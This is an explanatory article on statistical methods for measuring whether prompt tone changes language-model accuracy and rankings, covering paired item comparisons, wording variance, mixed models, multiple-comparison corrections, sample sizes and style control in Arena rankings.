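The definition works only if every kind of content can occur in both tones, a condition called overlap. The objection is strongest here because some content hardly ever does. Few people joke about their dog in a formal inquiry or cite a contract clause in a cheerful greeting. Lin and colleagues also describe a trade-off for researchers who work with existing texts. Describing the content in more detail omits fewer things that could bias the result, but makes it harder to find the same content in both tones. Writing matched prompts avoids much of this difficulty, but it means studying messages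 that few people would send.

It is sensible to test natural prompts as well as the controlled set, which shows the effect of changing the opening. Natural prompts show what happens when people write formally or casually in their own way. To collect them, a researcher could give volunteers the facts of the rental and ask some to write to a company's official help desk and others to a friendly acquaintance, with no rules about length or wording.

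Researchers also need samples of real use, because prompting habits change. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts contained fewer politeness markers and more indirect, implicit or fragmentary requests. Users had chosen to share these conversations publicly, so the prompts may not be typical, but they suggest that a natural set should include messages such as "bike rental 10 to 2, total?" alongside full sentences.

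If the natural prompts show a larger effect than the controlled ones, the researcher can look for what changed besides tone. Perhaps the volunteers who wrote to an acquaintance explained why they needed the answer, or left out the closing time. Making one of these changes to both controlled prompts, formal and friendly, would show how much of the gap it explains.

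## How can a tone effect be separated from the difficulty of the task?

The surest way to separate the two is to give a model every task in every tone and compare the results task by task. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty can look like an effect of tone. Suppose a company finds in its records that its assistant answered 82% of friendly messages correctly but only 58% of formal ones. Tone could have no effect on accuracy if customers write formally about hard problems, such as a disputed bill, and casually about easy ones, such as opening hours.

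The invented figures below show how this can happen. In them, the assistant gets 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard tasks right, whatever the tone.

| Messages | Share of easy tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58% |
| Friendly | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82% |

The whole 24-point gap comes from the mix of tasks. If the company gives the assistant every task in both tones, the gap disappears. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, for example, both tones would score 70%.

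If a task can't be repeated, such as one that issues a real refund, the company can choose its tone at random. This spreads hard tasks about evenly between the tones, but needs more tasks than repetition would to reach the same precision. If the company has only old records, it has to compare tasks of similar difficulty. People's judgments are a poor guide to that difficulty. In *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, 22 models took GPQA Diamond, the science test from the "Please" experiment, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

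Difficulty can also change unintentionally in a designed experiment. In the GSM-Symbolic study, researchers changed the names and numbers in 100 school mathematics problems, making 50 new versions of each. Accuracy fell, which they took as evidence that models don't really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reanalyzed 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, and after accounting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. With only 100 original problems, the reanalysis could easily have missed small changes in the other models.

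### Comparing each item with itself

For each item i, the researcher averages the model's accuracy over all runs in each tone and subtracts one average from the other:

dᵢ = accuracy on item i when friendly − accuracy on item i when formal

The estimated tone effect D is the average of these differences over the n items, and its standard error depends on how much they vary:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

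standard error = s / √n

Here, s is the standard deviation of the differences. With many items, the 95% confidence interval is D plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. An item that is equally hard in both tones adds zero to the sum, however hard it is.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for comparing two models, and it works equally well for comparing two prompts. Miller treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The standard error then describes how much the result would vary if the researcher drew a different sample.

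Pairing can greatly reduce the number of items a test needs. Suppose a model gets 80% of 570 items right in each tone, and 10% of the items switch between right and wrong when the tone changes. The standard error of the difference between tones is 2.4 points if the researcher ignores the pairing and 1.3 points if the researcher uses it. An unpaired test would need about three times as many items to reach 1.3 points.

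The formula assumes that items are independent. If a test has several questions about each reading passage, difficulty with one passage can affect the answers to all its questions. Miller gives a correction that groups related questions, and on one reading test it tripled the standard error. A tone study that asks ten questions about each medical case should therefore group the questions by case when calculating the standard error.

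### The 50-question result, item by item

In 2025, Dobariya and Kumar found that GPT-4o's scores with very rude and very polite prompts differed by two questions. They tested this difference by comparing runs, and the p-value was so small that they reported it as 0.0.

An analysis over items gives a very different answer. Suppose the rude prompts turned two wrong answers into right ones and changed nothing else. The differences are then two ones and 48 zeros, so D is 0.04, s is 0.198 and the standard error is 0.028. For 50 items the multiplier is 2.01 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval runs from about -1.6 to +9.6 points.

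McNemar's test, which counts only the items whose result changed, supports the same conclusion. If tone has no effect, each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so two changes would go in the same direction half the time (p = 0.5).

The interval could be wider or narrower, because the paper reports accuracy by tone and not by question. If five questions improved and three got worse, the average difference would be the same, but the interval would run from -7.4 to +15.4 points. If 20 questions each became 10 percentage points more likely to be answered correctly, it would run from 2.6 to 5.4 points. The second pattern is unlikely, because scores would then vary more between runs than they did. The very polite runs all scored 80% or 82%, and the very rude ones scored between 82% and 86%, so most questions probably had the same result nearly every time.

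One of Dobariya and Kumar's 2026 results has the same problem. On 570 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.3 points higher with threats than with neutral prompts, and the interval over runs was 0.7 to 1.9 points. If the results changed on 5% of the questions, the interval over items would be -0.5 to +3.1 points. Their question-by-question test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite avoids the problem.

### What more runs can and cannot show

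Runs measure repeatability, meaning whether the model would do the same thing again on the same questions. Items measure generality, meaning whether the result would hold for other questions. Miller's formula for the variance of a paired difference shows how each contributes:

variance of D = [ ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B) / K ] / n

K is the number of runs in each tone. The σ² terms are the average variances of the model's results when it answers the same question repeatedly in tone A or tone B. The ω² term is the variance of the true tone effect across questions. Adding runs reduces only the contribution of the σ² terms, while adding questions also reduces the contribution of ω².

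In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, increasing the number of runs from one to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even an infinite number of runs would reduce it only to 6.6 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, the noise from repeated answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, combining pairing with averaging reduced the smallest significant difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. One model's answers to two tones should be at least as similar as two different models' answers, so several runs per item are probably still worthwhile. The researcher should average these runs before calculating the standard error, not count each one as new evidence.

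Miller warns that setting the temperature to zero can turn noise within questions into differences between them. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, and one that it gets right 40% of the time becomes one that it always gets wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a similar problem with model judges. A judge gave the same scores in two sessions, which produced a perfect reliability coefficient, but a bad judge that repeated its scores would have received the same coefficient.

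Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all questions of that kind. If a company's assistant only ever receives the same 50 questions, a prompt that reliably fixes two of them is useful, even if it doesn't help with other questions. But claims about how rudeness affects language models are about generalized accuracy.

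### Wordings are a sample too

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with a thought experiment. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One researcher tests a list of nouns against a list of verbs and finds that people do better on the nouns. Another uses different lists and finds the opposite. Both results can be statistically significant and hold up with new participants, because each researcher has measured a real difference between two lists, but neither result shows anything about nouns and verbs in general.

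A researcher who compares one formal sentence with one friendly sentence can't tell whether a difference in the output comes from the tone or from the particular wording. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* calculates even its question-level intervals as if a single insult represented rudeness in general.

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that tests that ignored one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

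Rewording a prompt can change a model's accuracy even when the tone stays the same. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in a list of 20 words. It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when the prompt began "Here is a list" and the question came afterward. Both versions are equally polite, but if one had been labeled formal and the other friendly, the 28-point gap would have looked like a large tone effect.

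The remedy is to use several wordings per tone and include the variation between them in the standard error. For V wordings per tone, all used on the same n items with K runs of each, the variance becomes:

variance of D = ω²/n + 2σ²_w/V + 2σ²_iw/(nV) + 2σ²_r/(nVK)

Here σ²_w is the variance between wordings of the same tone, σ²_iw is the variance that arises because some wordings suit some items better than others, and σ²_r is the variance between runs. The number of items doesn't appear in the second term. If wordings of the same tone differ by a standard deviation of one point, a comparison of one formal and one friendly wording has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, even with a million items.

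The table compares three ways to allocate 20,000 requests, using invented variances of ω² = 0.02, σ²_w = 0.0001 (a standard deviation of one point), σ²_iw = 0.03 and σ²_r = 0.05.

| Items | Wordings per tone | Runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.7 |

Ten times as many items barely help here, while ten times as many wordings cut the error by more than half.

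### How large is the variation between wordings?

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated these components from real data. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in estimated accuracy, while all the terms involving wording together accounted for only 2.7%. Average accuracy across four wordings ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%.

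Researchers studying tone still need to account for wording. Messing was estimating overall accuracy, where item difficulty matters most. A paired comparison uses the same items for each tone, so difficulty cancels out and wording accounts for more of the remaining variation. The 1.4-point range is also larger than many reported tone effects.

Prompts being compared need the same format instructions. A fifth wording didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until they were cut off. Messing left this wording out of the analysis. Including it and marking the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

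Other recent studies report larger shares. According to Messing, *Brittlebench* (2026) attributes nearly half of the variance in performance to changes that keep a question's meaning. This figure is an upper bound because *Brittlebench* ran each version of a question only once, so the figure includes some random variation between runs. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), ten prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of ideas, almost as much as the choice among 12 models (41%). Those prompts used different strategies, so the 36% does not measure the effect of wording alone. The percentages are not directly comparable, because each depends on the task, the prompts and how many results the researchers averaged.

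To isolate the effect of tone, a study has to separate it from the effect of wording within each tone. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) has a suitable design, with three tones and ten wordings of each, but it measures prompt variation as the standard deviation across all 30 prompts, which combines the two effects. The researchers could separate them with the same data by comparing the averages of the three tones with the spread among each tone's ten wordings.

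A few prompt wordings are enough to reveal a problem but too few to measure it well. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial based on simulated ratings, estimates the variance between four prompts at 0.053, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. In the same example, ratings agreed closely across five runs (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the models disagreed about which texts were better.

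### A model with a term for each influence

A paired average gives only one number, so researchers can fit a logistic model to see how tone, items and wordings each contribute. The model uses log-odds instead of percentages. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 50% chance has log-odds of 0, 73% about 1, and 95% about 2.9.

A suitable model for formal and friendly prompts is:

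ln(p / (1 − p)) = aₘ − bᵢ + t·F + wⱼ + vₘ·F + uᵢ·F + gᵢₘ + hᵢⱼ + kⱼₘ

Here p is the probability that language model m answers item i correctly with wording j. F is 1 for a friendly wording and 0 for a formal one.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aₘ | Ability of the language model |
| bᵢ | Difficulty of the item |
| t·F | Average effect of friendly tone |
| wⱼ | Effect of this wording compared with others in the same tone |
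| vₘ·F | Extra effect of friendly tone on this language model |
| uᵢ·F | Extra effect of friendly tone on this item |
| gᵢₘ | How far this item is easier or harder than usual for this language model |
| hᵢⱼ | How well this wording suits this item |
| kⱼₘ | How well this wording suits this language model |

Suppose a model has an ability of 1.5 and an item has a difficulty of 0.5. With a formal prompt, and all other terms at zero, the log-odds of success are 1.0, which is a 73% chance. A friendly tone adds 0.2 on average and the particular greeting adds 0.1, but friendliness lowers the log-odds on this item by 0.5. The total is 0.8, so the chance of success on this item falls to 69% even though friendliness helps on average.

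In the statistics program R, a researcher can fit this model with the lme4 package:

`glmer(correct ~ friendly * model + (1 + friendly | item) + (1 | wording) + (1 | item:model) + (1 | item:wording) + (1 | wording:model), family = binomial)`

The terms in parentheses are random effects, which treat items and wordings as samples from larger populations and estimate how much they vary. Language models are outside the parentheses because researchers usually choose a few on purpose. By default, R reports the tone effect for one reference language model, so the researcher must average over the language models to get t.

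"Friendly" in the item term is the part people most easily leave out. Without it, the analysis assumes that tone affects every item equally, apart from chance and the quirks of each wording, and the standard error can be too small. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises adding such a term when the condition varies within items, unless the software then fails to find a stable solution.

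Failures of that kind are common. Długosz and colleagues ran into them with a much simpler model, which had one effect for the new versions of the problems and one difficulty term for each original. They switched to bootstrapping. They drew 100 problems at random with replacement, kept all the versions of each, refitted the model, and repeated the process 2,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of problems. The standard method had given significant results for two more language models than bootstrapping did, and for one of them the fit was unusable. A researcher on tone can bootstrap the simple paired difference in the same way, without fitting a logistic model.

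### Items that react differently to tone

The first two terms of the model, ability minus difficulty, are the Rasch model from item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies it to language models, treating each as a test taker. A common extension gives every item a discrimination value, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Estimating these values takes many language models, so the extension is of little use in a tone study with three or four.

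Item response theory can also handle ratings. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each version of a judge's prompt its own parameters and each text one underlying quality. This separates the effect of a strict prompt from the effect of a bad text, which could help when the outcome is a score for warmth or style.

Exam designers also check for differential item functioning, meaning that an item is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. For example, an arithmetic question about cricket might be unfair to students who don't know the game. In a tone study, the groups are the formal and friendly versions of the test, and an item functions differently if its uᵢ is not zero.

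*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English tests with translated versions. An average of 48% of school mathematics problems functioned differently in translation than in English, as did 32% of MMLU items. Translation changes every word, so changing only a greeting should affect far fewer items.

The check looks for items that shift more or less than the rest, so it would miss an effect where friendliness made every item equally harder. Comparing each item's results in the two conditions would detect that. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) makes such comparisons between Chinese and English questionnaires, and deliberately avoids calling them differential item functioning. A tone study needs the average paired difference to measure the overall effect, and the item terms to measure departures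 from it.

### Why harder items can look more sensitive

The same shift in log-odds changes accuracy by different amounts depending on the model's starting accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy when a friendly tone adds 0.4 to the log-odds.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.2% | +7.2 |
| 50% | 59.9% | +9.9 |
| 80% | 85.6% | +5.6 |
| 95% | 96.6% | +1.6 |
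| 99% | 99.3% | +0.3 |

In this example, tone has the same effect on hard and easy items, even though the gap is 10 points on hard items and less than 2 points on easy ones. The gap is smaller on easy items because scores near 100% have little room to improve, which is called a ceiling effect. A researcher who compared only the gaps might wrongly conclude that tone matters more for hard problems.

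The problem appears in real data from Ball and colleagues' counting task. The table compares their two wordings on lists of different lengths. Each figure is based on 500 trials.

| Words in the list | Question first | List first | Difference (points) | Difference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 7.6 | 1.26 |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 27.4 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 28.0 | 1.24 |
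| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 31.2 | 1.70 |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 8.4 | 0.61 |

The better wording seems to help almost four times as much with 20 words as with 10 when the effect is measured in percentage points, but the two effects are nearly identical in log-odds. With 10 and 40 words, the gains are similar in percentage points but very different in log-odds. A study should report both scales, because percentage points measure how many more answers are right, which is what users care about, while log-odds are better for testing whether tone acts more strongly on some items than on others.

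Log-odds become unreliable when accuracy is close to 100%. On the 50-question test, GPT-5-nano scored 99.6% with most tones and 99.2% with rude prompts. The gap is 0.7 in log-odds, larger than the shift in the example above, but it comes from only two answers out of 500. The simple logistic model also ignores the floor on multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options gives about 25%.

To test whether tone matters more on hard items, researchers must also use separate sets of answers to define difficulty and to measure the tone effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, and tone has no effect. If the "hard" items are those the model failed in its one formal run, the formal score on them is 0% by definition, while the friendly score will be about 50%. Separate runs with a neutral prompt give a fairer measure of difficulty.

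### Many comparisons and extreme cases

Seven tones make 21 pairs. If tone had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. To reduce this risk, the Holm correction orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* reports uncorrected confidence intervals because the number of planned comparisons was limited. Those intervals imply that the smallest p-value among the 54 comparisons within individual subjects is about 0.007. The Holm correction requires 0.0009, so none of the four significant results remains significant. Of the 18 comparisons that pool several subjects, one remains significant after correction. Llama 4 Scout scored 1.94 points higher on humanities questions with neutral prompts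 than with very rude ones (p of about 0.0016, against a limit of 0.0028). This result would not be significant if all 72 comparisons counted as one family, so researchers should define the family before they see the results.

A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among statistically significant results. Dobariya and Kumar used it when they found tone effects in 39 of 57 subjects. But correcting for many tests doesn't fix a test that uses the wrong unit of analysis. If these tests compared runs, as the paper's main analysis of the same model did, they show little more than that the results were repeatable on ten questions per subject.

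Selecting the largest differences creates a similar problem. The gap between the best and worst of seven tones is never negative, and chance alone makes it sizable. If random changes in wording gave ten-question scores a standard deviation of half a question, or five percentage points, the average gap would be about 13.5 points even if tone had no effect. The largest gaps among 57 subjects would be well above that average.

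Messing gives a formula for the expected gain from trying K options and reporting the best one:

expected gain = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

The Z values are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the size of the noise. For the 11 emotional sentences in EmotionPrompt, the first factor is about 1.59. With noise of 3 points, the best sentence would seem to add nearly 5 points even if all 11 were equally good.

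The same reasoning applies to the single questions that Meincke and colleagues listed as gaining most from "Please" or "I order you". By luck alone, the largest difference in each direction would be about 19 points, far less than the actual 61 and 63. The listed differences are probably still somewhat too large, because lucky results make a question more likely to be listed. The researchers could check this by choosing the questions from the first 50 runs and measuring their differences in the other 50.

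### How many items are enough?

For one run in each tone, the number of items needed is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / δ²

Here q is the share of items whose result changes between the tones, and δ is the smallest average difference worth detecting. The value 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ (80% power). This is Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to answers that are either right or wrong.

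| Share of items that change | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 250 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 490 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 980 |

If a change of tone alters the result on 10% of questions, a 50-question test can reliably detect only differences of about 12.5 points. With 570 questions the limit is 3.7 points, and with 1,446 it is 2.3. Most reported tone effects are smaller than that. Averaging several runs lowers these limits when the model's answers vary from run to run, but using only one wording per tone raises them.

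A short pilot can estimate q. It should also run the same prompt twice, because some answers change even when the wording stays the same. If 6% of results differ between two identical formal runs and 10% differ between a formal and a friendly run, much of the change is ordinary variation, and extra runs will help.

A non-significant difference does not show that tone is harmless. To show that, a researcher should decide in advance how large a difference counts as negligible, say one percentage point, and check that the whole 95% confidence interval lies within that limit in either direction. If 10% of items switch between right and wrong when the tone changes, this takes more than 3,800 items with one run each, even when the observed difference is zero.

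## Can tone change which model looks better?

Tone can change which of two models scores higher. In the tone experiments so far, this has happened only between models with similar scores, and no experiment has shown that the change would hold on other questions. Tone may also have an indirect effect when people judge the replies. A friendly prompt may draw a longer or warmer reply, and people may vote for that reply over another correct one.

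### How tone can reorder two models

If a rude prompt lowers every model's score by two points, a model that scores 85% still leads one that scores 80%. The order can change only if there is an interaction, meaning that rudeness lowers one model's score more than the other's. The leader's score must drop more than the other model's, and the difference between the two drops must be larger than the original gap.

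The table shows the clearest reversal in the May 2026 results from Dobariya and Kumar, who tested four models on 570 questions.

| | Neutral | Rude | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 79.8% | -2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | -0.3 |
| GPT-5-nano minus GPT-4o | +1.1 | -1.2 | -2.3 |

The interaction, the -2.3 in the bottom corner, is about twice the original gap between the two models, so their order flips. The other two models were too far from the rest to change rank, so Gemini 2.5 Flash came first and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite last in all seven tones.

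Tone can also change the gap in percentage points between two models when it affects both equally in log-odds. If rudeness lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.4 for both, a model at 90% falls to 85.8% and a model at 80% falls to 72.8%. The gap grows from 10 points to 13, but the first model still scores higher.

### What would show that the reversal is real?

GPT-5-nano leads by about six questions out of 570 with neutral prompts and trails by about seven with rude prompts. Dobariya and Kumar compared tones within each model, so their significance tests do not show whether tone affects the models differently.

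To test whether tone affects the two models differently, a researcher would subtract GPT-4o's change from GPT-5-nano's on each question and calculate the standard error of these differences across questions. If the change of tone alters 10% of GPT-5-nano's results and 5% of GPT-4o's, independently of each other, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference then runs from -5.5 to +0.9 points, which includes zero.

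Even if the interaction is significant, proving a reversal requires testing each gap separately, because GPT-5-nano has to be truly ahead with neutral prompts and truly behind with rude ones. If the two models differ on 15% of the questions, reliably detecting a lead of 1.1 points takes about 9,700 questions with one run per model. For example, GPT-5-nano trailed by 8.1 points with threatening prompts, so the interaction is -9.2 points, which is probably too large to be noise. But its 1.1-point lead with neutral prompts is as uncertain as before.

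The researcher would also need several wordings of each tone, with the neutral and rude ones matched in length.

A later experiment did not reproduce the reversal. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* used the same 570 questions but asked for step-by-step answers, and GPT-4o beat GPT-5-nano in all seven tones. However, the order of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o now depended on tone. Gemini led 90.1% to 87.8% with the neutral prefix and trailed 87.7% to 89.0% with the rude one. In the May results, Gemini had led GPT-4o by at least eight points in every tone.

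The new interaction is larger, at -3.7 points. Its interval excludes zero if tone changes 5% of each model's results, and just reaches zero if tone changes 10%. GPT-4o also led with the very rude and threatening prefixes, so the pattern is fairly consistent. But the hostile prefixes also demanded an immediate answer, which conflicted with the system prompt, so the models may have differed in how they handled that conflict rather than in how they responded to hostility.

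### Earlier evidence from formatting and paraphrases

Before anyone tested whether tone could change how models rank, researchers had found that other small changes to a prompt could. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models included three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon 7B and GPT-3.5.

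The median gap between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion Llama 2 model led the other by at least two points in one format, it had a 14% chance of trailing by at least two points in a second format. In 76% of those reversals, paired tests on 1,000 examples found both leads statistically significant. The reversal between GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o lacks this kind of evidence.

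In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models, most of them small, on paraphrased instructions. They used GPT-3.5 to write about 5,000 paraphrases for 25 tasks and checked them by hand. For 14 more tasks, they used paraphrases that other researchers had written. The tests covered about 6.5 million combinations of model, instruction and example.

One study used Kendall's W to measure how well paraphrases of the same instruction agreed on the ranking of models. W is 1 when every paraphrase gives the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings have little in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. One model, T0pp, ranked first of 11 on a reasoning task with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's average score by 28 points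 and raised a larger one's by 46.

Each instruction was tried on only 100 examples, so chance explains some of the changes in rank among models with similar scores. The biggest changes are also the extremes among thousands of paraphrase pairs. Neither study varied politeness or warmth, but together they show that a ranking based on one prompt can change when the prompt is reworded.

### Are newer models less sensitive?

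The more recent evidence is mixed. *Brittlebench* tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on prompts with typos, extra punctuation, paraphrases and added text. The added text, which included personas and emotional phrases, is the category closest to tone. The table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, on six multiple-choice tests. Each figure uses the most harmful change in its category.

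| Model | Typos and other word changes | Personas, emotional phrases and other added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

All the models except GPT-5 lost almost no accuracy when GPT-4o paraphrased the question, but every model lost accuracy when words were damaged. When several losses are each measured in a single run, the largest tends to overstate the typical loss. Letting GPT-5 reason at length might also have made it more stable, though step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from word changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

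A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This percentage makes the effect look larger than it is, because even one swap between two nearly tied models counts as an altered ranking. Extra quotation marks and line breaks had the largest effect, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 between the old and new rankings. The correlations were about 0.9 for split words and spaces around punctuation.

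Larger changes to a prompt can also change how stronger models rank. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on seven tests, first with one standard prompt and then with the best of five prompting methods for each model. The ranking changed on five of the seven tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini scored 77.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3% with the standard prompt. With the best prompts, o3 Mini scored 78.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.6%. Both gaps are within the margin of error. The effect was clearer on a test of medical calculations, where o3 Mini's 13-point lead disappeared. Most of the improvement came from telling models to reason step by step, so these results concern instructions, not tone.

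### When the scoring creates the difference

Some of the measured sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice tests, the traditional method takes the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability, without letting the model write an answer. If the model was about to begin "The correct option is", those probabilities may be a poor guide to the answer it would have given. For other tests, the traditional method extracts an answer by fixed rules. In the alternative method, a model reads the full reply and judges whether it matches the correct answer.

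On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points under traditional scoring and half a point with the judge. Model rankings were also more consistent across templates with the judge. The table shows the average correlation between rankings from different templates, with the same models in both columns.

| Test | Traditional scoring | Model judge |
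|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The traditional method for MATH already recognizes equivalent expressions, so the judge made no difference there. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge about which answers were correct.

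Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. That fits the easier tests better than the hardest one, GPQA Diamond, where the rankings still agreed only moderately when the judge scored the answers. The annotators also found that Gemma 2 was always right or always wrong across the 12 templates on only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions they checked, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Scoring can't explain why the other answers varied between right and wrong, because people had read them.

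The same problem could affect tone experiments. It may be one reason GPT-5-nano's 11-point spread across tones shrank to less than a point once the model could reason first and end with a clearly marked answer. Reading the replies that were counted as wrong, or scoring them again with a judge, would help show whether it was.

### When the judge responds to style

Many rankings depend on which of two replies a judge thinks is better, rather than on whether a reply matches an answer key, so style can affect the result. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users see replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. Statistical software turns the votes into a ranking.

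In April 2025, Arena studied the tone of the replies, using a Gemini model to label each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies won 64% of votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative replies also narrowly beat neutral ones, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to mock them. When Arena adjusted the ranking for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customized that version of Llama "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted in Willison (2025).

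The cheerful replies may also have been more accurate or more complete, so these percentages don't show that people prefer the warmer of two equally correct replies. Testing that would require pairs of replies with the same content in different tones.

Model judges have their own biases. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the automatic test Arena-Hard, found that length was the most influential style feature in its analysis. *Brittlebench* also cites research in which model judges favored their own text. If a friendly prompt makes one model's replies longer but not another's, a judge that favors length could reverse their ranking even if accuracy stays the same.

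### How style control works

Style control tries to estimate how models would rank if their replies had the same style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced Arena's version in August 2024. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths:

ln(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

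Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two replies in one style feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The β and γ values are the ones that best fit all the votes. The fit can separate strength from style because the same model writes longer replies in some contests than in others.

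For length, the difference is divided by the total:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. Rescaling the result then makes different features comparable.

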